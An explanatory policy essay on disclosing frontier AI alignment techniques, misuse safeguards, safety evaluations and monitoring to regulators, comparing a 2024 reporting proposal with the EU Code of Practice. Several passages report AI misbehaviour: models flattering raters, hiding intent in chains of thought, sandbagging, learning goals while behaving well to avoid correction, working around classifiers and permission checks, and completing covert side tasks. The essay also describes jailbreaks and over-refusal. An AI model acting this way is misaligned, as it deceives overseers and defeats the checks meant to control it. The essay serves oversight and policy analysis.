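# Disclosing alignment techniques and malicious-use safeguards to frontier AI regulators

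## Where the proposal comes from and who would receive the information

Companies that build the most capable AI models know far more than anyone else about how those models behave and how well their protections work. Governments increasingly ask them to disclose how they trained a model to behave as intended, what stops people from misusing it, how they tested both, and what they watch for once the model is in use. A regulator (here, any public body that receives safety information from developers, whether or not it can compel them to provide it) needs this information to judge a model's safety. But some of it would help attackers get past the protections or rivals copy the product, so what to disclose depends on who will see it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers should report and who should receive each item.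 One item, "model alignment and safeguards", covers most of the disputed material.

### Frontier models, alignment and safeguards

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The regulatory sense of "frontier" comes largely from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They applied it to foundation models (general models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk, for example by letting a non-expert design a new biological weapon. They included models not yet proven dangerous because dangerous abilities can appear without warning during training, or after release when users find new ways of working with a model, so a definition that required proof would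 apply too late. As a first approximation, they pointed to the amount of computation in a training run, something like 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Such a model is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and it gains knowledge and skill in the process. But predicting text is only loosely related to giving accurate and helpful answers, which is usually what the developer wants. Alignment techniques are training methods meant to close that gap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Further training then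 adjusts the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This technique is effective, but its characteristic failure is that a model trained too hard for human approval may learn to flatter or deceive the people who rate it. A regulator who knows how a developer aligned a model therefore has some idea of which failures to look for.

Safeguards are measures that prevent, block or detect harmful use. A developer can keep hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a classifier (a separate model that scores prompts or answers and blocks or flags those above a set threshold), and watch accounts for signs of malicious use. Developers combine these measures because each one lets some harmful use through. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that researchers have got past refusal training just by putting a harmful request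 in the past tense. Safeguards also overlap with alignment techniques. Training a model on attempts to trick it, so that it learns to resist them, is both.

Misuse can also happen without any intent to harm, through out-of-domain use, which means using a model for a purpose or in a setting that nobody designed or tested it for. For example, a clinic might rely on a general chatbot to work out drug doses. If the developer never tested the model for this, nobody knows how often it gets a dose wrong.

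Developers use safety evaluations and monitoring to find out how well their alignment techniques and safeguards perform. A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. It may be a fixed set of questions or red-teaming, where people play the attacker and adapt as they go. Monitoring means watching a model's use and behaviour for signs of harm, either after release or inside the company.

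### Why a regulator has to ask

Anyone with an account can question a released model, but its answers do not reveal what data the developer used, what safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues say developers often keep all of this to themselves. An outside laboratory cannot easily find out by building a copy, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

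Regulators depend most heavily on companies for information about models that are used only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these models generate none of the user complaints, press coverage and academic papers that follow a release whether or not the company cooperates, so regulators cannot independently establish which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. These systems may also have fewer protections, because companies often run "helpful-only" versions for research that comply with any request. Kwon and Casper contrast regulators' limited view of internal models with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where a company submits its trial protocols before and during testing. Similar access would not be enough to put an AI regulator in the same position,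 because mature safety-critical industries often work to measurable reliability thresholds, and computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

Still, some evidence suggests that closer access helps. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The testers found several ways around the classifiers, including messages in cipher and universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard across many requests), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. These accounts come from the companies.

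Where no law requires it, developers decide whether to share this information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses one company's commitment to inform governments. The commitment applied only if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In that case, the company said it would "aim to" share relevant information, which "may" include evaluation results and mitigation plans. The paper gives the company 50% on this point and calls for more precision.

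Anderljung and colleagues had already set out in 2023 the main ways for a government to get more information: invite voluntary disclosure, require disclosure, audit the companies, or protect whistleblowers. They also recognized the danger in collecting this information, and advised governments to ask only for what is clearly necessary, limit how long officials keep it, and let few of them read it. They left open exactly what a developer should report and whether anyone besides the government should receive it.

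### What developers would report

Kolt, Anderljung and two others who wrote the 2023 paper took up those questions a year later with six new colleagues. The ten came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind. Two of them worked at Google DeepMind, and Kolt did the research for the new paper there. Part of the proposal thus comes from inside the industry that would do the reporting, which is relevant when reading the provisions that protect commercial secrets.

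Kolt and colleagues wanted reporting to make people more aware of severe risks, push developers towards better safety practice, and give governments enough knowledge of the technology to regulate it sensibly. Existing records did little to serve these aims. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harms that had already happened, but it left out near misses, known vulnerabilities and risks that developers could foresee. Kolt and colleagues described three categories of information that developers could add.

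| Category | What developers would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical documents on current models; current and upcoming training runs, including data, human feedback, training objectives and training techniques; present and expected applications | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety evaluations before and after release; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
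| Mitigations | Model alignment and safeguards; organisational risk management, such as security standards, screening of staff and customers, and audits | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

In the one-sentence entry on alignment and safeguards, the authors ask for an explanation of the developer's alignment techniques, its steps against malicious use and other misuse (such as out-of-domain use), its safety evaluations, and its monitoring procedures. They are less clear about how deep the explanation should go, calling for a "detailed explanation" in one place and a "description" in another. However, they say that nobody can gain meaningful insight into a model trained by human feedback without granular information on the feedback, the reward model, and the policy (the model being trained). This suggests that they had in mind more than a brief promotional summary.

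The proposal is meant to work either as a voluntary arrangement or as part of a law, and it discusses obstacles to both, including trade secrets and legal liability. It leaves open whether developers should report at a fixed time before or after release, or whenever a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk.

### Who would receive it

Governments would receive all of the information. Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs four qualities before it takes on this role. The first is information security, so that highly sensitive material does not spread. The second is technical competence, the ability to understand a report and draw conclusions from it, which takes expertise in AI and in fields such as biology. The third is governance capacity, which means the staff, money and legal authority to act on the report. The fourth is independence, which means the body has reason to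 act impartially and systematically. A body with these qualities could consult specialists elsewhere in government, ask the developer follow-up questions, run or request further evaluations, and recommend changes to the rules.

The authors doubted that any government had the full combination, and called it a new "muscle" that would take time and talent to build. They also thought it might be better to send cybersecurity reports to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) surveyed public information on 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for disclosure and reporting in just over 40% of them, and arrangements for passing risk information across borders in fewer than 30%. An arrangement on paper is weak evidence that officials could understand a report or keep it safe.

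The likely recipients named in the proposal included the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom, along with several American bodies such as the National Security Council and the Federal Trade Commission. The two institutes have since changed their names to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, respectively, and the American arrangements have become less transparent. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Its Office of the National Cyber Director has since declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

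Other developers come next, under a reciprocity rule that lets only those that contribute information receive any. Kolt and colleagues expected this rule to encourage companies to participate and to prevent outsiders from benefiting without contributing. A participating company would learn about risks, harms and mitigations, check its own models for dangers that others had found, and revise its safeguards, but it would not see how its competitors build their models. Kolt and colleagues use the term "differential disclosure" for giving different information to different recipients.

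A company could meet the reciprocity condition without being trustworthy with what it learns. The proposal requires strong information security from governments and independent experts. Developers should send reports over secure channels, but the proposal lists no matching security requirement for developers that receive them. It also suggests that all frontier developers could join, whatever their country, including those that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. On that reading, a company in a rival state could gain access to everyone else's mitigations by reporting its own.

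Independent experts from universities and civil society would see roughly what the participating developers see. Besides security, the proposal calls for these experts to have expertise in some field of risk, preferably one where the government is weak, and a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways somebody might exploit a system. They would advise both developers and governments, including on what developers should report. The general public would not receive the information.

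### Capability or mitigation

The proposal depends on telling development details apart from mitigations, because development details would go only to the government, while mitigations would also be shared with competitors. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two overlap considerably and give alignment as an example. They write that information on the best alignment techniques is "both a model capability as well as a risk mitigation tool". They leave it unclear whether such information should go only to governments or also to other developers and experts, and how much of it those others should see.

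Reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to classify as a capability or a mitigation, because the training that teaches a model to refuse a request for nerve gas also teaches it to follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. The proposal lists human feedback, reward functions and training techniques under training runs, which only governments see, but it shares the explanation of alignment techniques with everyone in the scheme. A developer could hardly write that explanation without revealing a good part of the training run. Classifying the technique as a capability would deny other companies a safety method they might have adopted, while classifying it as a mitigation would give them a better product at a competitor's expense.

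Charnock and colleagues build on the earlier paper in their proposal for internal models. They sort information mainly by level of detail, so the public would receive summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would receive the sensitive details. This avoids having to classify alignment techniques, though someone must still decide how much a summary can safely contain.

The appendices to the 2024 paper give worked examples, and the one on biology partly shows how information would be divided. Only government would receive a list of all the biology-related training data and methods for making a model better at particular biological tasks. Developers and experts would also receive decisions on whether to include dual-use biology (research that can serve medicine or weapons) in the training data, and training methods that make a model hold back from dangerous biological work. The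 division seems to depend on purpose, with government alone learning what makes the model more capable and the whole group learning what restrains it. But general alignment training does both, and the cybersecurity appendix doesn't show who would receive information about it, because the mitigations listed there are measures such as security standards and access controls, not training methods. The authors expressly decline to define the boundary. The independent experts would advise governments on the categories, but nobody in the scheme has the job of ruling on a disputed item.

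## What a full report would contain

Kolt and colleagues' main list covers alignment and safeguards in one sentence, which names four kinds of content. Their biosecurity appendix is far more concrete. The table sorts its items under those four kinds.

| Kind of content | What Kolt and colleagues list for biosecurity |
|---|---|
| Alignment techniques | Fine-tuning and other methods that make a model refrain from particular dangerous tasks |
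| Measures against misuse | Decisions about dual-use biology in the training data; defences against jailbreaks; decisions about letting the model call outside biological tools that nobody has evaluated; identity checks on users who want dual-use capabilities; access limited to what each user needs |
| Safety evaluations | Test methods; size and skills of the testing team; tools and extra training that testers gave the model; results, especially what the model adds to non-AI methods |
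| Monitoring | Records of access to dual-use capabilities and of rule-breaking; procedures for investigating users; incident reporting; a plan for responding to deliberate misuse |

A developer could answer any of these items with one line or a server full of code. Separating four levels of detail helps because different people could exploit each one. For training-data filtering, the first level is existence, where the developer says that it removes some hazardous biology before training. The second is design, which covers the topics it removes and how it recognises them. The third is measured performance, such as how much hazardous material the filter missed in a test and how much harmless biology it removed. The fourth is the working artefact, which is the filter itself and the list of documents it removed. A weapon-maker could use that list to find hazardous material, but would learn almost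 nothing from the performance figures.

The appendices mix these levels. Most of the biosecurity items are descriptions and decisions, so they belong to the design level. For cybersecurity, Kolt and colleagues also want a list of known vulnerabilities in the hardware and software behind a model, with the developer's reasons for using those products anyway. Only the government would receive this list, which makes sense because an intruder could use it to plan an attack.

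### Alignment techniques

Alignment training usually starts from a written specification of how the model should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model spec. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the main ways of training a model to follow such a specification in its report on mitigations. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. Another method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a variant that uses AI feedback, another model compares the answers instead of people, using the specification as its guide. This is cheaper than paying people, though the trained model may pick up the judging model's mistakes.

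With either kind of feedback, developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because training may otherwise settle on odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. For models that act on a computer, the score can come from the task itself, such as whether a program the model wrote is secure.

Each of these methods has known side effects. The Frontier Model Forum mentions long-winded answers that score well without being helpful, and over-refusal, where a model declines ordinary medical questions. A model may also learn an unintended goal if pursuing it earned good scores in training, and might then behave well only to avoid further correction. The training is also shallow enough that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

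Training can also make a model harder to supervise. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use monitors to check it for signs of bad intent. If training penalises what appears there, the model may learn to keep its reasoning looking innocent. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies and regulators, recommends that developers report whether their training has had this effect. It counts at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought. The problem can also grow from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A regulator told only that a company used reinforcement learning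 would not know about any of these problems.

Reporting that the techniques exist takes a sentence or two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It describes training meant to produce an assistant that fits the constitution, and mentions paid workers who choose between answers. Nobody could do much with this information, since frontier developers all train in roughly the same way.

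A design-level account would add the instructions those workers follow, the principles that guide the AI judges, the kinds of task the model practised on, and the order of the training stages. Rivals could use it to avoid a good deal of trial and error. OpenAI gives less detail than this when it attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It says where the changes were made but not what they were.

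Measured performance means how often the trained model departs from its specification and how bad the side effects are. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. A regulator would also want both counts, because half the predecessor's total could still be high. Attackers could exploit results that point to a particular weakness. For example, Anthropic discloses that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

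The working artefacts are the comparison data, the reward model, the training code and the weights. A rival could use the data and code to train a competing product, and anyone with the weights could try to remove the model's refusals with a few dozen harmful examples.

### Measures against misuse and out-of-domain use

Developers first filter the training data, using keyword lists and classifiers to remove documents on subjects such as weapons development. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they don't rely on this alone because the pathogen papers that would help a weapon-maker also help a vaccine researcher, so a strict filter makes the model much less useful for medicine. The Forum also notes that a model can piece together a dangerous answer from harmless sources, or get the missing knowledge from a document the user supplies.

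Trained refusals are the next barrier, and they can vary by user. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

Classifiers check the conversation from outside the model. The simplest is a general language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. A developer can also train a dedicated classifier, or a probe, which is a small calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how one company built a classifier. Staff wrote rules separating permitted from restricted biology, developed training examples from them, then trained and tested the classifier. When it flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It later rewrote the rules, and in its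 tests the number of biology requests diverted to the less capable model fell by about 85%. Anthropic still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug development.

Customer checks and tiered access determine which safeguards apply to each user. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after staff manually review the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. OpenAI planned to let a group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work before anyone else. Tool limits restrict what the model itself can do. A developer may run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to networks or files, or require a person's approval before it executes code.

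None of this does much about out-of-domain use. A classifier for biological weapons will not stop a clinic from asking a chatbot for drug doses, and the Frontier Model Forum's report covers only severe risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. For out-of-domain use, a developer can report the users it had in mind, the uses it tested, the uses it forbids or allows on conditions, and how it learns of other uses. Kolt and colleagues would limit disclosure of the intended users of a model's biological capabilities to government, which seems too narrow. The clinic most needs to know that nobody tested the model for dosing. An attacker could do little with that fact, although a rival might learn something about the developer's commercial plans.

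Disclosing only that a measure against malicious use exists gives an attacker almost no help, but it can also mislead a regulator. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. During those eleven months, Anthropic could truthfully have told a regulator that it had biological classifiers. The company disclosed the gap itself in an August 2026 risk report.

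Developers choose which traffic a classifier covers and what it tries to block. Anthropic has published four categories of cybersecurity use for Fable 5, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. It also describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, and says it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Attackers could use the categories to disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one, but honest security workers need them to know what the model will help with.

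Measured performance rates broken down by topic or language could help an attacker find the weakest spot, while a single overall rate would help much less. The working artefacts are the classifier, its training examples and its threshold. Someone who obtained the classifier could test disguised requests on it in private, without risking their account.

### Two error rates and a threshold

An example shows which of these numbers a regulator needs. Suppose users have 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 10 of those conversations are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

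| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious conversations | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 9,999,990 harmless conversations | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. If a person spent five minutes on each, the developer would need more than 100 full-time reviewers to find nine or ten bad conversations a day. The developer is more likely to block flagged conversations automatically, which would turn away thousands of honest users, or to pass them to a second, better classifier.

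A developer that reported only the 95% catch rate would leave all this out. A classifier could catch 100% of malicious conversations by flagging every conversation. The 0.1% rate of false flags is no better by itself, since a classifier that flagged nothing would have no false flags. Combining the two into one accuracy figure doesn't help either. The classifier in the example is right about 99.9% of conversations, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9999%.

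A classifier's threshold has no meaning outside that classifier. Say the classifier gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1, and the developer blocks everything above 0.8. After retraining, the same threshold might catch 60% of malicious conversations, or 99%. Developers may even choose a rate first and derive the threshold from it, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper. They set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection of chats. A regulator who knows how often the classifier catches malicious conversations and how often it refuses ordinary ones already knows what the threshold achieves. If the regulator wants to know how many more ordinary conversations a stricter setting would refuse, the developer can supply both rates for several settings and leave out the scores.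 The regulator needs to know that the rates belong to the setting in use, and to hear when the developer changes it. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could use the threshold to work out how well a request must be disguised.

Real systems can produce fewer false flags than the invented one. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier generation. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. These are shares of all traffic, not just harmless traffic, but misuse is so rare that the two are almost the same. The reduction came partly from arranging classifiers in two stages. The first uses little compute and screens everything. The second uses more compute and looks only at what the first has flagged, which was about a tenth of the traffic in one version.

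The catch rate is harder to establish because it depends on who is attacking. If every attempt independently had a 5% chance of being missed, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a developer can close an account after a few flags, but a catch rate is still of little use without a description of the attackers. Cunningham and colleagues also report how much effort the attackers made. In more than 1,700 hours, their testers found no single method that drew out all eight forbidden answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

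### Safety evaluations

An evaluation consists of a task, a way of scoring it, and something to compare the score with. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had experts plan attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Among the chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Because there were so few raters and they disagreed so much, a regulator would learn more from the individual ratings than from an average.

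The tidier numbers from automated tests are not necessarily better. On a virology test that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic doubts that these scores reflect whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop the test. A developer that reported the scores accurately but left out this doubt would mislead a regulator.

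Scores also depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability. A model can do badly because it refuses, lacks the right tools, or stops early. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biological tests on a "helpful-only" version, and found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. In ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 out of 16 steps on its own and 12.6 when the test software prompted it to continue after it stopped. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and Delaney and colleagues want developers to address this possibility before they cite a low score as evidence of safety.

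METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluator, found that all twelve companies' policies included measures to protect deployed models, but only seven included commitments to draw out models' full capabilities in testing. The details of tools and fine-tuning that Kolt and colleagues request would let a regulator see what testers had done.

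A full report would give results both with and without safeguards. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack on an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts. With them on, Fable 5.1 hands requests flagged by classifiers to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that the public version offers no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. The first result alone might lead a regulator to think the release reckless, but without it the regulator would not know how much depends on the classifiers. The report would also specify which safeguards were off in each test. Without the classifiers, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to a set of harmful requests 94.67% of the time with no added instructions, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions that Anthropic's own chat site adds.

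The safeguards need their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing them both singly and together, since parts that work alone can fail in combination, and notes that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. For Fable 5.1, one outside firm spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests testing the cyber safeguards. It obtained no complete attack from the model alone, but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed these and judged that most involved help its policy allows. A regulator would need the transcripts, not just the company's summary, to judge this for itself.

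Knowing only that a developer tested for biological risk is of little use to anyone, including a regulator. Rivals could copy the design of a test for free, and a very detailed task description could show someone building a weapon which steps experts consider decisive. Measured results could help an attacker choose which model to target and for what purpose, and could show a hostile government how advanced another country's models are.

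The working artefacts are the questions, answer keys, scoring software and transcripts. A would-be weapon-maker could find correct answers to dangerous questions in them, and a developer could inflate its scores by training on the questions. Yet proposals for reporting often include these artefacts. Delaney and colleagues call for a technical annex with the prompts, the scoring criteria and the software that testers built around the model, so that others can reproduce the results. Kolt and colleagues include the "underlying code and data" of evaluations among the documents on risks and harms, which competitors and outside experts would also receive. They evidently saw the danger, since in their biosecurity appendix they would require developers to explain how they kept hazardous information from spreading during evaluations. But they don't say whether biological test sets should be an exception.

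### Monitoring

To monitor a model, a developer logs its conversations, or its actions if it works on a computer, and software searches the logs for signs of trouble, either immediately or later. Later analysis can reveal patterns that a live classifier missed, though it reduces users' privacy somewhat. People review cases that the software cannot settle. The Frontier Model Forum describes responses that become stronger with severity. The developer may block an answer, end the session, send the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, go to the police. For biology, Kolt and colleagues add a procedure for investigating users, a channel for reporting dangerous abilities discovered after release, and a plan for deliberate misuse.

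Developers also monitor the models that their own staff use. They worry partly about the employees and partly about the model, which may have access to the company's code and training systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending after-the-fact monitoring to most internal work by AI agents. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, with a system that parallels its internal one.

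Delaney and colleagues are the most specific about what to report here. They wrote their guide to fit the laws of California and New York and the EU's code of practice. A developer would make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that using the model internally is acceptably safe. In it, the developer would consider whether the model, or a malicious employee, has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. To address opportunity, the developer would explain what its monitors look for, how often they run and who reviews the output. If the monitor is itself an AI model, the developer would also report what share of known bad behaviour it flags and how often it raises false alarms, the same two rates as for a classifier. The developer could measure the first rate by training a model to sabotage or deceive and checking whether the monitors catch it.

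To prevent one-sided reporting, the guide also says developers should present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain why they left out any kind of evidence the guide lists. If new evidence significantly undermines the safety case, they should send a full update within 14 days.

Figures from Anthropic show why a regulator needs to know what share of misbehavior a monitor catches. Internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. In a separate test, researchers searched for the prompts that made the model best at acting covertly. With those prompts, it completed a forbidden side task undetected in 22% of attempts in one setting and about 14% in another. The two results do not conflict, because the test was far more adversarial than daily work. But the 0.01% figure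 includes only what the monitors noticed, so the real rate could be higher.

Disclosing that monitoring exists may even help, since it can deter misuse. The design is more sensitive, because a malicious customer or employee who knew what the monitors check for, and when, could plan around them. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues would put everything about malicious insiders, including vetting and access rules, in a confidential annex for the regulator. They would also have companies consider, when deciding on redactions, that a misbehaving AI system might read the published text. Performance measurements could show an employee or customer which kinds of misconduct usually escape notice. The working artefacts are the detection rules and the logs. An attacker could practise evading the rules, and anyone who obtained the logs would have other people's private conversations.

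Developers already make such distinctions when they redact what they publish. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some passages to protect intellectual property and others to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. Its February 2026 risk report has separate headings for monitoring coding agents, proposed code changes and security, but redacts one appendix entirely, including the title. As a partial check on redactions in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic lets technical staff and some outside reviewers read the missing text, and asks its reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. A regulator with only the public version would have to trust the company's account of what it removed.

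## What current rules require developers to hand over

Existing rules cover much of what Kolt and colleagues asked for, but they divide the information differently between regulators and the public. In the European Union, the regulator receives an unredacted account of each model's safeguards, and the public may get a summary. Three American states require developers to publish an account, which they can redact, and state officials mostly see the same version as the public. Britain relies on companies to share information voluntarily. China requires providers to file a safety assessment before they open a service to the public.

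### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act gives little detail about what providers should write down. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies that detail. Anderljung, one of Kolt's co-authors, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups.

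Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

For each covered model, signatories give the AI Office a Model Report, which contains most of what the regulator learns about alignment and safeguards. To explain its alignment techniques, the developer describes the training method and data at a high level and supplies the model's specification. The specification includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before a conversation).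 The AI Office therefore learns in some detail how the model is meant to behave, but may get only an outline of how the developer trained it to behave that way.

Measure 7.3 partly makes up for this by requiring developers to describe all their safety mitigations and the limitations of each. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. A developer that had accidentally trained against its model's chain of thought, as Anthropic did, would probably have to say so here. The Code also suggests that developers tell the AI Office if a model's reasoning has become harder for people to read.

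The same measure covers safeguards against misuse. The examples of mitigations in Measure 5.1 of the Code include filtering the training data, screening prompts and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The developer must explain how its mitigations meet the Code's standard, which includes being robust enough against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, so confirming that a classifier exists is not enough. Developers must also describe the different versions of a model in use and how their protections differ. Such a description might have revealed that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

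Measure 7.3 mentions neither of a classifier's two error rates. A developer could hardly argue that a classifier withstands attack without reporting something like the share of attacks it catches. It could more easily leave out the rate of false flags, since these inconvenience honest users but do not add to systemic risk. The AI Office still has some reason to ask for that rate, because a developer will be tempted to loosen a classifier that blocks many paying customers.

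The rules cover out-of-domain use less thoroughly. Developers must describe how people have used the model, how they expect people to use it, and what they are unsure of. But their report is limited to systemic risk, so it would probably omit a clinic's use of a chatbot to look up drug doses.

The requirements for safety evaluations are the most demanding. Developers must hand over all results that help explain the model's systemic risks. They must describe the tasks, the scoring, how they drew out the model's abilities, and what access and resources the testers had. They must also compare the scores with those of people and of other versions of the model, and compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. This covers nearly everything Kolt and colleagues wanted to know about biological testing, and it would let the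 AI Office spot a low score that resulted from weak testing.

Developers must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents a company from submitting only favourable transcripts. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check its results. If 10% of a test's transcripts contained some flaw, such as a correct answer that the software marked wrong, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one. If 1% contained the flaw, the chance would be about 5%, and the AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Under the Code, it can ask for a "sufficiently large number". Developers must also include any transcripts that materially affect how a risk is understood. For a biological test, either kind of sample may contain correct answers to dangerous questions,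 so the AI Office may receive usable hazardous information along with the descriptions.

The Model Report has no separate heading for monitoring. Developers commit to monitoring their models after release, and the Code lists methods such as rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums for patterns of use, and checks on chains of thought that outsiders cannot see. Developers must describe any screening of prompts and answers because it counts as a mitigation. But Measure 7.3 does not require them to report how often monitors run, who reviews flagged material, or what share of known misconduct the monitors catch, all of which Delaney and colleagues think developers should report.

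### Who sees the Model Report, and when

The AI Office can request more than the report itself. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep a "detailed description" of their safety mitigations, their evaluations and the model's architecture, and to provide it on request. They must keep these documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and must also be able to produce a record of key decisions about risk. The AI Office thus gets a description of everything at the outset and can ask for more detail where something looks doubtful, which limits how much sensitive detail it holds about models that raise no concerns.

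Measure 7.7 lets developers redact the Model Report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. An American company, for example, might have to leave out nuclear weapons information that the US government classifies. It could not remove a passage just because it considered it a trade secret or useful to attackers. It would instead rely on the AI Office, which the AI Act requires to keep the report confidential.

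The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. The interim version must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the material required by Measure 7.3. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office received the full description of its safeguards and test results. After that, developers update the report when something seriously undermines their reasons for release. For their most capable models, they also update it at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due out in less than a month, or the model is as safe as one they have already assessed.

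The public gets much less. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards, and developers may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. Competitors have no right to more than these summaries, whereas Kolt and colleagues proposed that participating developers receive each other's explanations of alignment and safeguards. The Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods but leaves the arrangements to them.

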